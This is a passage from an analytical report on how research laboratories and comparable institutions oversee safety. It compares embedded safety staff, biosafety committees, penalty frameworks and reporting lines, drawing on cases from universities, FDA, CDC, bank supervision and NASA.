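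### Whether closeness makes overseers lenient

Embedded safety staff may come to share the group's view and excuse its habits. The same risk applies to anyone who works alongside the people they oversee, including the outside evaluators whom some AI companies now let in. Banks' risk officers face a similar tension because they are supposed to both enforce rules and be helpful partners to the business.

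Eastern offers some support for the worry. One health physicist told Huising that when you find a fault and fix it, "there is no record" and nobody outside the laboratory knows. This spared researchers embarrassment, but managers could not tell whether a laboratory kept making the same mistake, or whether a health physicist had let something serious go. The EHS coordinators deferred to faculty, were much bolder with the central EHS office, and sided with researchers over the closed doors. They did not always side with researchers, though, and the list above the sinks was more restrictive than many laboratories were used to.

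Bank supervision offers more evidence. US agencies have stationed resident examiners at the largest banks, but were reconsidering the practice when Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift* came out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned of "cultural capture", where regulators come to share the industry's views, usually through shared education or experience. According to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, guards against this by moving the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years and having other staff review the findings before the bank gets the final conclusions.

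GAO also recommended that examination teams keep drafts of key documents, which could show whether someone had softened a finding. According to GAO, the regulator had tightened its documentation standards by October 2022. More recently, GAO has urged another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to rotate its examiners (American Banker, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*). These precautions are sensible, but they do not show how often capture happens.

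*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how physical proximity affects examiners' judgements. The researchers used confidential ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of US bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings and from financial and market data, then measured how far the examiner's rating differed from the prediction. The difference was 0.027 of a grade larger for examiners who visited the bank than for those who worked remotely, or about 12 per cent of the average difference. It was 0.033 of a grade smaller for examiners based 50 or more miles away than for those based nearer.

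Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners who are closer to a bank learn things that are not in the public data. In support, they found that visits mattered mainly at privately held banks, about which outsiders know least. But an examiner charmed by the bank would also depart from the prediction, and the size of the departure does not show whether the examiner was too lenient. The differences are also small, and the study compares visits with remote work, so it does not test what happens when an examiner stays for years.

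Beyhaghi and colleagues cite research by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that when supervisory offices closed and examiners ended up farther from their banks, oversight weakened and banks took more risk. Work by Amit Seru, a finance professor, points the other way. He used a fixed rotation between federal and state regulators to compare how they rated state banks. State regulators were more likely to raise a bank's rating and federal regulators to lower it, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of his seminar. This is only indirect evidence of capture, because state regulators may be closer to local banks but also have different incentives. On balance, the banking research gives more reason to worry about distance than closeness, though it provides little evidence about long residence.

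A study of the US Army suggests how to get the benefits of close working relationships with less of the risk. For the thesis *Warriors versus experts*, DiBenigno (2016) spent 30 months studying conflict between commanders, who wanted units ready for missions, and mental health providers. Making particular providers the commanders' points of contact helped, while the providers still worked among colleagues from their own profession. Those colleagues protected them from being co-opted, according to an account of the study by NNED, a behavioural health network. DiBenigno calls this arrangement "anchored personalization" and also describes a "dark side" of close relationships that lack such an anchor.

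Eastern's health physicists spent their days in other people's laboratories but belonged to a group with its own professional standards. The coordinators had a weaker tie to other safety staff through their weekly meetings. If a single wealthy laboratory hired a safety officer who went months without seeing other safety staff, that officer would have no such tie.

Rotating university safety staff every five years would lose much of what a health physicist learns in 40 years, and each new officer would have to rebuild goodwill with researchers through favours. Having a colleague from another department join a few visits a year would be less disruptive and might catch habits that the regular officer no longer notices.

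Record-keeping is harder to get right, because researchers accepted correction partly for its privacy. Safety staff could record the type of fault and the date without naming the person, and name the laboratory only if the fault was dangerous or kept recurring. Managers would then learn, for example, that researchers in several laboratories were putting needles in the rubbish, which probably means the training is bad. A researcher who admitted doing so would have no reason to regret it.

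## Safety committees and what they can decide

A safety officer can only persuade a PI, even after building years of goodwill in the laboratory. Some committees can do more, such as refusing the approval a PI needs to begin an experiment or taking away the PI's laboratory, while others can only advise. Nearly all of them are called some version of "safety committee", so it is easy to assume that one has the powers of another.

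### Four bodies with similar names

A department safety committee consists mostly of faculty and staff from one department, and the department head typically chooses the members. At Eastern University, according to Huising and Silbey, these committees offered consultation, monitoring and recommendations.

An institutional biosafety committee can veto certain experiments, and NIH requires institutions to have such a committee as a condition of its grants. *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*, from the University of Kansas Medical Center, quotes NIH's rule that the committee needs at least five members who together have the expertise to assess the research. At least two must have no affiliation with the institution. At Tulane University, these two represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Senior administrators appoint the members.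 At Tennessee Tech (2026), the president appoints them for three years and decides whether to reappoint them. At Virginia Tech, the senior vice president for research appoints members, but department heads, the biosafety officer and existing members can all propose candidates, and people can nominate themselves.

A university-wide safety committee can have disciplinary powers. At Eastern, the university's president gave the committee authority to call scientists to account and close laboratories.

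A joint committee includes both workers and managers, and in some places the law requires one. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rules for ORS 654.176; contents* (2015) requires that half its members represent the employer and half be employees who volunteer or whose colleagues elect them. The employer must pay the employees for their time and keep written records that the state can inspect. Oregon OSHA's *Safety Committees and Safety Meetings* lets employers hold safety meetings instead. Of the types of safety committee, the joint committee gives ordinary workers the most seats, but its job is to make recommendations, as Oregon OSHA (2008) explained when it revised the rule.

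| Body | Members | Who appoints them | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department committee | Faculty and staff of one department | Typically the department head | Advise, monitor and recommend |
| Institutional biosafety committee | At least five people with relevant expertise, two of them outsiders | The president or a senior vice president | Refuse approval for certain experiments or set conditions |
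| University committee (at Eastern) | People from across the university | Apparently the president | Discipline scientists and close laboratories |
| Joint committee (in Oregon) | Equal numbers of employees and employer representatives | Colleagues elect the employees, or they volunteer; the employer picks the rest | Recommend |

One laboratory might have to deal with all four. Oregon's rule covers public and private employers, which would normally include a university. Researcher-led safety teams, such as Minnesota's, also have committees, but those committees have none of the powers of a biosafety or disciplinary committee.

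### Approval before the work starts

Suppose a PI wants to insert a gene into dengue virus and infect animals with the result, and a postdoctoral researcher fears the change will help the virus spread. Stop-work rules deal badly with this kind of dispute, and a biosafety committee is better placed to handle it.

NIH (2024) sorts organisms into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. Group 4 is the most dangerous, and level 4 has the strictest containment. Dengue viruses belong to Risk Group 2. Anyone who wants to insert genes into a Risk Group 2 organism needs the committee's approval first. The PI has to submit a signed document that identifies the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the carrier used to insert them, the host, any protein the new gene is meant to produce, and the proposed containment.

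The committee then has to approve both the risk assessment and the biosafety level. Researchers usually work with Risk Group 2 organisms at Biosafety Level 2, even in animals. But the guidelines recommend a higher level for putting dengue into animals or studying how it is transmitted, so the committee could insist on Level 3. If the PI thinks this is excessive, the experiment can't start until they resolve the disagreement. The committee can't allow less containment than the guidelines specify on its own, because that also needs NIH's approval.

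Other experiments get more or less scrutiny. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on can require approval from NIH's director after at least 15 days of public comment. For some low-risk work, the PI only has to notify the committee when the work begins, and some other work is exempt.

When work needs approval in advance, the PI must persuade the committee that it is safe enough to begin. Once an experiment is running, the burden shifts to anyone who wants to stop it, and most stop-work procedures set the threshold at imminent danger. A committee can refuse approval simply because it has doubts, or it can approve the work with conditions. For organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population, the guidelines suggest considering stricter containment until there are enough data to justify relaxing it. Refusing approval before work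 starts also avoids the risk of spoiling samples or leaving a half-finished reaction to overheat.

The postdoctoral researcher still has a problem, because the PI fills in the form and none of its five items covers disagreement within the laboratory. Tulane makes its committee responsible for resolving concerns that people bring to it, but a worried researcher would have to approach it without the PI's approval. The committee might also notice the danger on its own, since its members can see which gene the PI wants to insert. That requires the PI to fill in the form honestly and completely, which the researcher who left out part of a plague project did not do.

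Once work begins, the committee depends on other people to tell it what is happening. At Virginia Tech (2019), the biosafety officer periodically inspects laboratories and reports significant problems to the committee and to the senior official responsible for compliance. A committee is also too slow for an emergency. When colleagues were discussing penalties, a chemistry professor at Eastern said, "you don't want a committee that takes time to get together". Advance approval therefore can't replace the power to stop work.

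It also covers only some hazards. NIH's current guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, so they do not require a committee to review work with unmodified pathogens or experiments like the one that exploded at Minnesota.

Reviewing every proposal would delay safe projects as well as dangerous ones. If a committee took four weeks over each of 100 proposals and found a serious problem in two, the reviews would cause 200 project-weeks of delay for each problem found. Researchers can do other work while they wait, and catching one bad experiment may be worth far more than that delay. Still, a stop-work order has the advantage of delaying only work that somebody has objected to.

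NIH's draft replacement for the guidelines would extend review to more hazards but ease it for the milder ones. According to NIH, one member or a small group could approve some experiments for the whole committee, including work with unmodified Risk Group 2 organisms. The current rules do not allow such delegated approval. The change would save time but make the committee less useful to safety staff as a way to keep an unwelcome decision from looking like one person's. The reviewer could still pass a difficult case to the full committee, according to the CITI Program (2026), a provider of research compliance training. Approvals would last up to three years, and PIs would need new approval for any change that could affect the safety assessment.

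The draft would also make the veto harder to ignore. Institutions would have to tell NIH when researchers work without approval, and post incident reports and the committee's minutes online. A PI who skipped the review would risk embarrassing the university in front of its main funder. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026. In March, ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, asked for biosafety committees to have clear authority and for their funding to be comparable to that of other compliance committees. This suggests that its members think biosafety committees have less of both.

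### How Eastern wrote its penalties

Eastern's consent decree with the EPA required it to describe the consequences of breaking its safety rules. Huising and Silbey sat in on the meetings where a planning committee worked these out. In the first year the committee produced two pages of guidelines with little debate. The final version ran to twelve pages and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, safety staff, and the faculty and managers who represented the laboratories. Most of the additions were qualifications and guiding principles.

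The committee sorted incidents into three grades. A minor incident was unintentional and isolated, and caused no harm or immediate risk. A moderately serious one posed a moderate immediate risk or was a limited, repeated failure. An incident was very serious if someone had broken the rules intentionally, kept breaking them, caused significant harm or created a significant immediate risk of it. No incident would carry a "mandatory sentence". Each department would build up its own "common law" for grading incidents, and safety staff would try to keep the departments consistent.

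The members disagreed about how closely anyone should watch researchers. A facilities coordinator said clutter could be hazardous and described a motor that had melted and dripped hot plastic on the floor, inches from packing material. One professor then warned against becoming "hygiene police", since some students live with more clutter than others.

They also argued about whether to keep records. Someone pointed out that if nobody wrote down oral warnings, a researcher could get five from five different people and never have to fix the problem. The laboratories' representatives wanted no record of small lapses, because they feared that the system would automatically treat them as serious. The laboratories largely won the argument. A minor incident would lead to a discussion and perhaps an oral warning, and would be recorded only if it came up in an official inspection. The safety representatives'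 weekly checks would stay out of the database too.

It was harder to settle who would tell a professor that the laboratory was breaking the rules. The head of radiation protection said his staff went to the PI about minor infractions only if they became regular, and he wanted to know when staff should do so. The chemistry professor who thought committees were too slow saw a role for the EHS office, which would know whether someone with a problem in one area had problems in others. The attorney wanted PIs to accept responsibility but did not want to tell them how to run their laboratories. She acknowledged that there was at least one professor nobody was going to tell what to do, and said the department would have to "pick up the slack" in such cases.

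The final chain of responsibility ran up the academic hierarchy and left out the safety staff. It made clear whom to blame but did little to settle who would confront a PI. The safety staff were most likely to find a fault, but they had no responsibility for disciplining anyone. The academics above the PI had that responsibility but mostly heard about faults from others, and had to deal with the PI as a colleague afterwards.

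For very serious incidents, the framework listed eight possible consequences:

- a review by peers
- a written plan to correct the problem
- an appearance before the university committee to explain what had happened and get a plan approved
- limits on the person's authority to buy or use hazardous materials
- suspension or loss of the laboratory's authorisation to operate
- suspension of research funds
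- closure of the laboratory
- personnel action, up to dismissal

On paper these powers are formidable, especially the power over money. But the head of radiation protection could recall only three cases that had reached the university-wide committee in more than 25 years. In one, a scientist had intentionally broken the rules and admitted it in an email. That case went to the president, who recommended dismissal.

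Those three cases came before the new system, and he may have been thinking only of radiation. The number could be low because serious offences were rare or because the threat of punishment worked as a deterrent. Even so, the design gave people many chances to keep a case from reaching the university committee. Whoever found the fault could settle it with a conversation, and if it went further, the draft principles had the department's own committee grade it. A PI's closest colleagues therefore had a large say in whether the university committee heard about it. Professors in the planning group wanted most things handled locally and the university committee reserved for extreme cases.

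The planning committee was better at defending itself. When the attorney edited its finished draft, mostly for grammar, the members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time. They asked for complete minutes and recorded votes before they would continue. The members, who were researchers' representatives and department coordinators, had no individual power over the attorney, but together they could delay a document the university had promised to the EPA.

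Huising and Silbey conclude that the system buffers faculty from the consequences of their actions, although they suggest that the buffer may "paradoxically create an effective margin of safety". The buffer is the layer of coordinators, representatives and specialists who surround an uncooperative PI and correct problems themselves. Their suggestion is plausible for a missing waste label, but much less reassuring for a dangerous experiment that only the PI can call off.

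### Whether workplaces with committees have fewer injuries

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety committees reduce injuries in research laboratories. The best-known evidence comes from British factories. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 government survey to compare 432 private manufacturing sites with different safety arrangements, adjusting for size, industry, region, union membership and the make-up of the workforce.

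Workplaces where management handled safety alone had an estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees. Where there was a committee and unions had appointed all the workers' representatives, the estimate was 5.7 lower, a reduction of just over half. British regulators and unions quoted that figure for years. But even the original results were odd. The estimate was 4.9 lower for workplaces whose committees had no union appointees, but only 3.4 lower for those whose committees had some. If union backing made committees effective, one would expect a mixed committee to do better than one with no union appointees.

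Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the results. They rebuilt the sample as closely as the published description allowed and got 436 sites instead of 432, but most of the effect disappeared. They attribute this to the number of variables. The original analysis had 42 for 432 sites, and some categories contained only a handful of factories, so small differences in the sample could change the result. They then merged the categories, so that any committee or workforce representative counted as a joint arrangement, and repeated the analysis on a later survey from 1998.

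| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, management alone | Injuries per 1,000, joint arrangement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 data, committee with all worker members union-appointed | 10.6 | 4.9 | −54% |
| Nichols and colleagues, same comparison | 5.1 | 4.5 | −12%, not significant |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 data, merged categories | 3.4 | 2.9 | −15%, just short of significant |
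| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, merged categories | 16.3 | 15.6 | −4%, not significant |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, adjusted for two-way causation | 36 | 26 | −28%, significant |

The adjustment in the last row is meant to correct for the most serious problem in this research, which is that dangerous workplaces may be more likely to form committees. In a made-up example of 100 factories of equal size, half are dangerous and would have 20 injuries per 1,000 workers a year without a committee, and half are safe and would have 5. A committee prevents a fifth of injuries wherever it exists, but 40 of the dangerous factories have one and only 10 of the safe ones do. The factories with committees then average 13.6 injuries per 1,000 workers ((40 × 16 + 10 × 4) / 50), and those without average 8 ((10 × 20 + 40 × 5) / 50). Committees would appear to raise injuries by 70 per cent even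 though they cut them by 20 per cent.

This may be why Fenn and Ashby, whose work Nichols and colleagues summarise, found more reported injuries and illnesses where such arrangements existed. A committee might also make workers more likely to report an injury. If employers who already care about safety are more likely to set up committees, however, that can make committees look more effective than they are.

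Nichols and colleagues tried to remove the bias by predicting which sites would have joint arrangements, partly from average pay, and then using the prediction in place of the actual arrangements. This works only if pay has no link to injuries except through these arrangements, which is doubtful because dangerous jobs may pay differently from safe ones. The resulting rates of 26 and 36 are also well above the 16 injuries per 1,000 that the survey recorded in manufacturing, so the significant result is hard to trust. They conclude only that safety should not be left to management alone, and even that seems slightly stronger than their numbers support.

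The evidence on workforce representatives who have no committee behind them is even weaker. In 1995, British officials claimed that having such a representative cut injuries by 33 per cent. The figure appears to come from a statistically insignificant coefficient of −0.406 in the study by Reilly and colleagues, since e^−0.406 is about 0.67. The coefficient's sign reversed in the replication, and in the 1998 data the estimated injury rate was 18.8 per 1,000 with a representative and 19.8 under management alone.

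Oregon provides a different test because the state began requiring committees in 1991, which left employers less choice about having one. Compared with the two years before the change, enforcement of safety law in the two years after it was considerably stricter in unionised workplaces but only slightly stricter elsewhere. This does not show that injuries fell, but it suggests that a committee does more when its worker members have an organisation to back them, which many graduate students lack.

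Canadian research points in a similar direction but provides little evidence on the size of the effect. Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees*, reviewed 31 studies and found that a clear, broad mandate backed by real power from legislation or a union mattered most. Training, the choice of members and support from senior managers also mattered. Canada's Labour Program's *Research summary* (2025) reports no evidence that committees in workplaces without unions were less effective at reducing injuries. But that study relied on 233 committee members' ratings of their own committees, and most rated them very effective.

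### Whether professors will punish professors

Professors may hesitate to vote to close a colleague's laboratory because they may need that colleague's support next year, or because the colleague could point out faults in their own laboratories. Eastern's record is consistent with this concern, since its faculty kept most cases away from the university committee.

The argument for leaving safety committees to professors is that nobody else has the standing to influence their colleagues. A participant in the discussion recorded by the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety thought universities have little leverage over faculty unless they hire people who care about safety, reward them for it, or have their peers demand it. In one of Basbug and colleagues' interviews, only a department committee could get through to a PI who had ignored the safety staff for years. If a PI claims that an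 experiment can't be done behind a shield, other scientists can also tell whether that's true, whereas a safety officer may have to take the PI's word for it.

Both sides seem right, but about different tasks. Professors can judge each other's work and put pressure on each other, but they are reluctant to punish, so they are better used on the biosafety committee. Asking a colleague for stricter containment is much like asking for another experiment when reviewing a paper, and it delays the colleague by some weeks rather than ending a career. The PI also has to come to the committee, so nobody needs to start a confrontation. The committee may still be lenient, because members submit proposals of their own and two outsiders on a committee of five cannot outvote the other three. The outsiders can at least ask awkward questions, and published minutes would let other people see the answers.

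In disciplinary cases, it would help if the PI's closest colleagues did not decide whether a case goes further. The EHS office could automatically refer any serious finding that recurs for a third time, much as an unfixed problem moves up a level after 30 days under Syracuse's rules. Professors from other departments could then hear the case, since they would know enough to judge the science and have less reason to fear the PI. Someone would still have to carry out the penalty, though, and a dean who closes a well-funded laboratory also gives up its grants.

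## Whom the safety office reports to

A reporting line is the chain of people who supervise, pay, promote and can dismiss a member of staff. If a safety officer's reporting line includes someone who depends on the PIs' grants, the officer may lose budget or miss a promotion for making a firm decision. Institutions often address this by having the safety office report to someone more senior. The change costs little, because it mostly means redrawing the organisation chart, but the results have been mixed.

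### The parts of a reporting line

Two safety directors who "report to the president" may have very different jobs. One president might set the director's pay and hear disputes the day they are raised, while another might only sign an annual review and leave the budget to a vice president. A more useful description would include who sets the safety staff's pay and promotion, who sets their budget, who can dismiss them, and who hears disputes they cannot settle with the scientists, and how quickly.

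In July 2014, decades-old vials of smallpox, some containing live virus, turned up in a cold room of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory. The agency responded by setting up a central laboratory safety office, which formally opened in 2017. GAO's *Laboratory Safety* (2020) examined how the office was doing. FDA then had about 2,400 laboratories in seven divisions, which it calls centres.

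The head of FDA's safety office at first reported to the Commissioner, who runs the agency. In March 2019 FDA moved the head of the office down a level, to report to the Chief Scientist, and moved most of the centre directors up, to report to the Commissioner. These directors, who ran the laboratories, now outranked the person who oversaw laboratory safety. The Chief Scientist and two centre directors told GAO that the safety office had lost no authority, and FDA's leaders thought the Chief Scientist could give it more day-to-day support. The office's own staff said the centres had become less responsive to its requests. The head of the office also met the Commissioner less often, having previously done so every month.

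Each centre also had its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's managers. The safety office asked for PIs' names in inspection results to spot trends in particular PIs' laboratories. At one centre, managers told their safety staff to leave the names out of the results they sent to the office. The managers said this made inspections more collaborative. A safety officer at another centre said staff there would not use the office's standard checklist unless their managers told them to. The office could complain to a centre director, but FDA's policies did not require the director to respond and gave the office no next step if nothing happened.

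The centres also provided much of the office's budget, which it had to negotiate with them every year. One centre director thought the money should depend on the office showing that it added value to the centre's own safety work. But an inspector who has to please the people being inspected may go easy on them.

FDA has since fixed part of this. According to GAO, FDA changed its rules in 2024 to let the safety staff make unannounced inspections. The staff carried out 41 laboratory inspections between 2022 and August 2025. That looks low, since FDA had agreed in 2020 on a plan to inspect all its high-containment laboratories and a third of the others every year, though one inspection may cover several rooms. FDA reported in 2024 that the safety office had received $5.6 million from Congress and $1.79 million from a fund that the centres pay into, so about a quarter of its money still came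 from the organisations it inspects. In December 2025 GAO still considered the funding problem unresolved.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, said in its 2015 governance principles that a bank's board or the board's risk committee should approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer. The bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive can still get rid of an inconvenient risk officer, but can't keep the removal secret. A university could adopt the same rule for its head of safety at almost no cost.

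### Finance, research or the president

The best-known advice to universities on reporting lines comes from *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to enforce rules. The report followed a January 2010 accident at Texas Tech in which a compound detonated and a graduate student lost three fingers and injured an eye.

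Texas Tech had put its safety office within facilities, under the vice president who ran administration and finance. Its inspector frequently found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody fixed them. The office had no authority to close a laboratory and saw itself as a consultant. Some PIs thought that telling the chair about violations was "building a case" against them.

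Two senior officials did have power over the professors. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, was above them in the chain of command, and the vice president for research controlled research policy and internal research funds. The safety office had no direct link to either official, and nobody expected it to send them its findings. The department chair did get the findings, but chairs usually run laboratories of their own, which the CSB saw as a potential conflict of interest.

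The CSB concluded that whoever inspects research laboratories should report directly to an identified person or office "with organizational authority to implement safety improvements". Texas Tech moved its safety director to report to the vice president for research. This change was a sensible response to the fault the CSB had found, but the CSB gave no evidence on whether it made laboratories safer.

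The CSB's lesson also leaves open who that person should be, and every candidate has some conflict of interest:

| The safety office reports to | What that person can do | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Head of facilities or finance | Pay for repairs and equipment | Safety improvements come out of the same budget |
| Head of research | Enforce research policy and withhold internal funds | Is likely to be judged by the grants that PIs win |
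| Provost | Give orders to deans and department heads | Has to recruit and keep the same professors |
| President or board | Overrule all of the above | Depends on the university's income and reputation, and has little time |

Finance is a better place for a safety office to report than the Texas Tech case suggests. A safety director who works down the hall from the head of facilities may get a broken fume hood fixed sooner, which a PI usually cannot do alone. But if the problem is the facilities office's backlog, as at Eastern University, the director would have to complain about their own boss.

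The head of research has the opposite strengths. If a PI with $2 million a year in grants refuses to stop running a dangerous reaction overnight, the head of research can hold up the PI's next internal grant, which a finance officer cannot do. But if the PI threatens to move to another university, the head of research would have to explain the lost $2 million.

In 2016 the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), a group of mostly public research universities, published *A guide to implementing a safety culture in our universities*. The guide makes the president ultimately accountable for safety and recommends that each university appoint someone to lead the work, suggesting that the senior research officer "might be the ideal appointee". APLU's *Recommendations* also suggest a committee of faculty, safety officers and others to give researchers feedback. This advice is about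 who should lead a change in culture, which is a slightly different job from supervising the safety office. A senior research officer might be good at persuading professors to care about safety but still be the wrong person to decide whether to close a profitable laboratory.

The National Academies' *Safe Science* recommended that provosts, working with the faculty, make safety count in decisions about faculty promotion, tenure and salary. A PI who wants a promotion would then have a reason to listen to the safety office, whoever it reports to. This would have less influence on a professor who already has tenure and a large grant.

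Perhaps the best arrangement is for the head of research to supervise the safety office from day to day, and for the safety director to have the right to take a dispute to the president. The president should have a deadline for responding. Sweden's regulator usually responds to a disputed stop within about a day, while a university president might take three weeks to find the time. The president should also routinely receive inspection results. GAO found in 2016 that senior officials at eight federal agencies with high-containment laboratories did not routinely receive the results of their own agencies' inspections, typically because nobody was required to send them.

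### What became of the CDC's safety post

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created a senior laboratory safety post that reported directly to its Director, and the post has existed for over a decade. In 2014 CDC staff had sent anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead to laboratories not equipped for live anthrax, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. An accident with a dangerous strain of bird flu also became public that year. The CDC halted transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories and brought in outside experts.

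The findings in CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015) suggest that independence alone does not make a safety office effective. The CDC's existing safety office was outside the chain of command of the centres that ran the laboratories. But many scientists saw it as a compliance office without enough expertise in laboratory safety, and scientists in some divisions had little or no contact with it.

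The experts therefore recommended both higher rank and more expertise for safety staff. A biomedical scientist in the Director's office would lead the work, and authority over laboratory safety and its review committees would be held at the same level. Funding would come from a central source. The existing safety office would hire people with professional qualifications in research or laboratory safety, and a new fellowship would train scientists as safety professionals.

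The CDC did most of this quickly. One of the panel's chairs told CIDRAP News (*Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*) that the new associate director would report directly to the CDC Director. Stephan Monroe, who had been acting in the job since May 2015, was appointed permanently that September, and Infection Control Today confirmed the reporting line. The CDC also obtained an extra $7.25 million in fiscal year 2015 for priorities that included laboratory safety, according to Government Executive (2016).

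The post came with power over one kind of work. CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a new review board, governed by Monroe's office, whose approval was required for every protocol for inactivating dangerous material and moving it to a laboratory with less containment, the step that had gone wrong with the anthrax. Monroe also planned to meet bench scientists from every laboratory branch within a year, which might have helped overcome the old office's reputation for not knowing the work.

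The post seems to have lost rank within four years. A CDC organisation chart (2017) still placed Monroe among the Director's staff. By January 2019, CDC's leadership page listed the laboratory safety office among the offices a deputy director worked across, and CDC's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2019) revised the office's mission as part of a reorganisation of that deputy's area. Monroe may have kept some direct access to the Director, but the formal structure no longer guaranteed it.

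In February 2020 the CDC sent state and local laboratories a COVID-19 test that did not work. The office was responsible for laboratory quality as well as safety, and this was a failure of quality. A second group of outside experts found that the three laboratories that made the test answered to two different centres, with no strong leader across them (CDC, 2023). One of three kits failed the last quality check before release, and the CDC sent the test out anyway.

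The official in charge of the CDC's laboratory response said she had no power over the test's development, and she and other senior people said they learned of the failed check only months later. The director of the laboratory that designed the test, however, reportedly bypassed the emergency chain of command to speak to senior leaders. Scientists can also have direct access to senior leaders, and their access may be better than the safety staff's.

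The 2023 group's first recommendation was to have a senior leader for laboratories who would report to the CDC Director and whose duties would include overseeing safety. The 2015 group had asked for nearly the same thing. It had also warned that the CDC "must not see itself as 'special'", and a member of the 2023 group told KFF Health News that the CDC had considered itself "a bit special" and exempt from other people's rules.

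The CDC reorganised the office again in June 2023 and set up a centre for laboratory systems, according to CDC's *Reorganization of the Office of Laboratory Science and Safety*. In September 2024 it dropped "safety" from the office's name, as AABB's *CDC Reorganizes, Retitles Office of Laboratory Science and Safety* (2024) reported, but added the word to the name of a smaller office. The associate director remained the "single point of laboratory accountability" in the mission statement (CDC, 2024). The fellowship lost most of its scientists in the layoffs of February 2025, according to Newsday (2025).

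The 2015 reform may still have been useful despite the COVID-19 test, since the post had probably moved down a level by then and nobody knows how many accidents the review board prevented. But the history shows how much such a post depends on whoever is in charge. Similarly, the Commissioner who had championed FDA's safety office resigned just before it formally opened, and according to GAO, later Commissioners did not repeat the message that it mattered. Some centre directors had objected to the office's role while its head still reported to the Commissioner, and the same disagreements remained three years later.

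### Risk officers at banks

The closest thing to statistical evidence on reporting lines comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer monitors the risks that its traders and lenders take, and has a similar problem to a safety director because the people taking the risks also bring in the money.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management every year, based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their share prices fell less on their worst days. Over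 the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller share price falls on the worst days of the next year, and with higher returns on assets that year.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines at US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or went with worse results.

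These results are encouraging, but the reporting line may not have caused them. A cautious board is more likely both to want a powerful risk officer and to avoid risky mortgages. The risk officer's high pay would then reflect the board's caution. Using last year's score to predict this year's risk helps rule out the possibility that banks strengthened their controls only after getting into trouble, but it does not rule out caution as the cause, because cautious banks tend to stay cautious. A study of banks that a regulator had forced to change their reporting lines would be more convincing.

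The correlations are still some evidence that powerful risk officers do not stifle a business, since the banks that had them earned more. But share returns measure how well a bank served its owners, and a laboratory has no comparable daily figure for how much danger it is in. The findings give a university some reason to try a stronger reporting line, but little idea of how large the benefit would be.

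### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried something stronger than a reporting line. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had damaged its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff depended on the programme for their resources.

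The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to grant each waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A safety office that reports to top management still has to persuade someone to act, whereas under this design a programme manager who wanted a waiver would have to persuade the authority, much as a PI has to persuade a biosafety committee.

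NASA first gave this power to selected engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer, and later spread it among engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres. In an early test of the arrangement, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. The NASA Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

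Direct access to the top let the objectors make their case in writing, before the flight, to the person who could cancel it, and Griffin had to take the decision personally. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing never got their case to the top. Griffin still went ahead with the launch, and the safe landing doesn't settle whether he was right.

The shuttle's later record also does not show whether changing the safety office's reporting line made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost only two in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three ((111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68). NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, so any improvement could have had other causes.

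### Whether independence costs safety staff their knowledge

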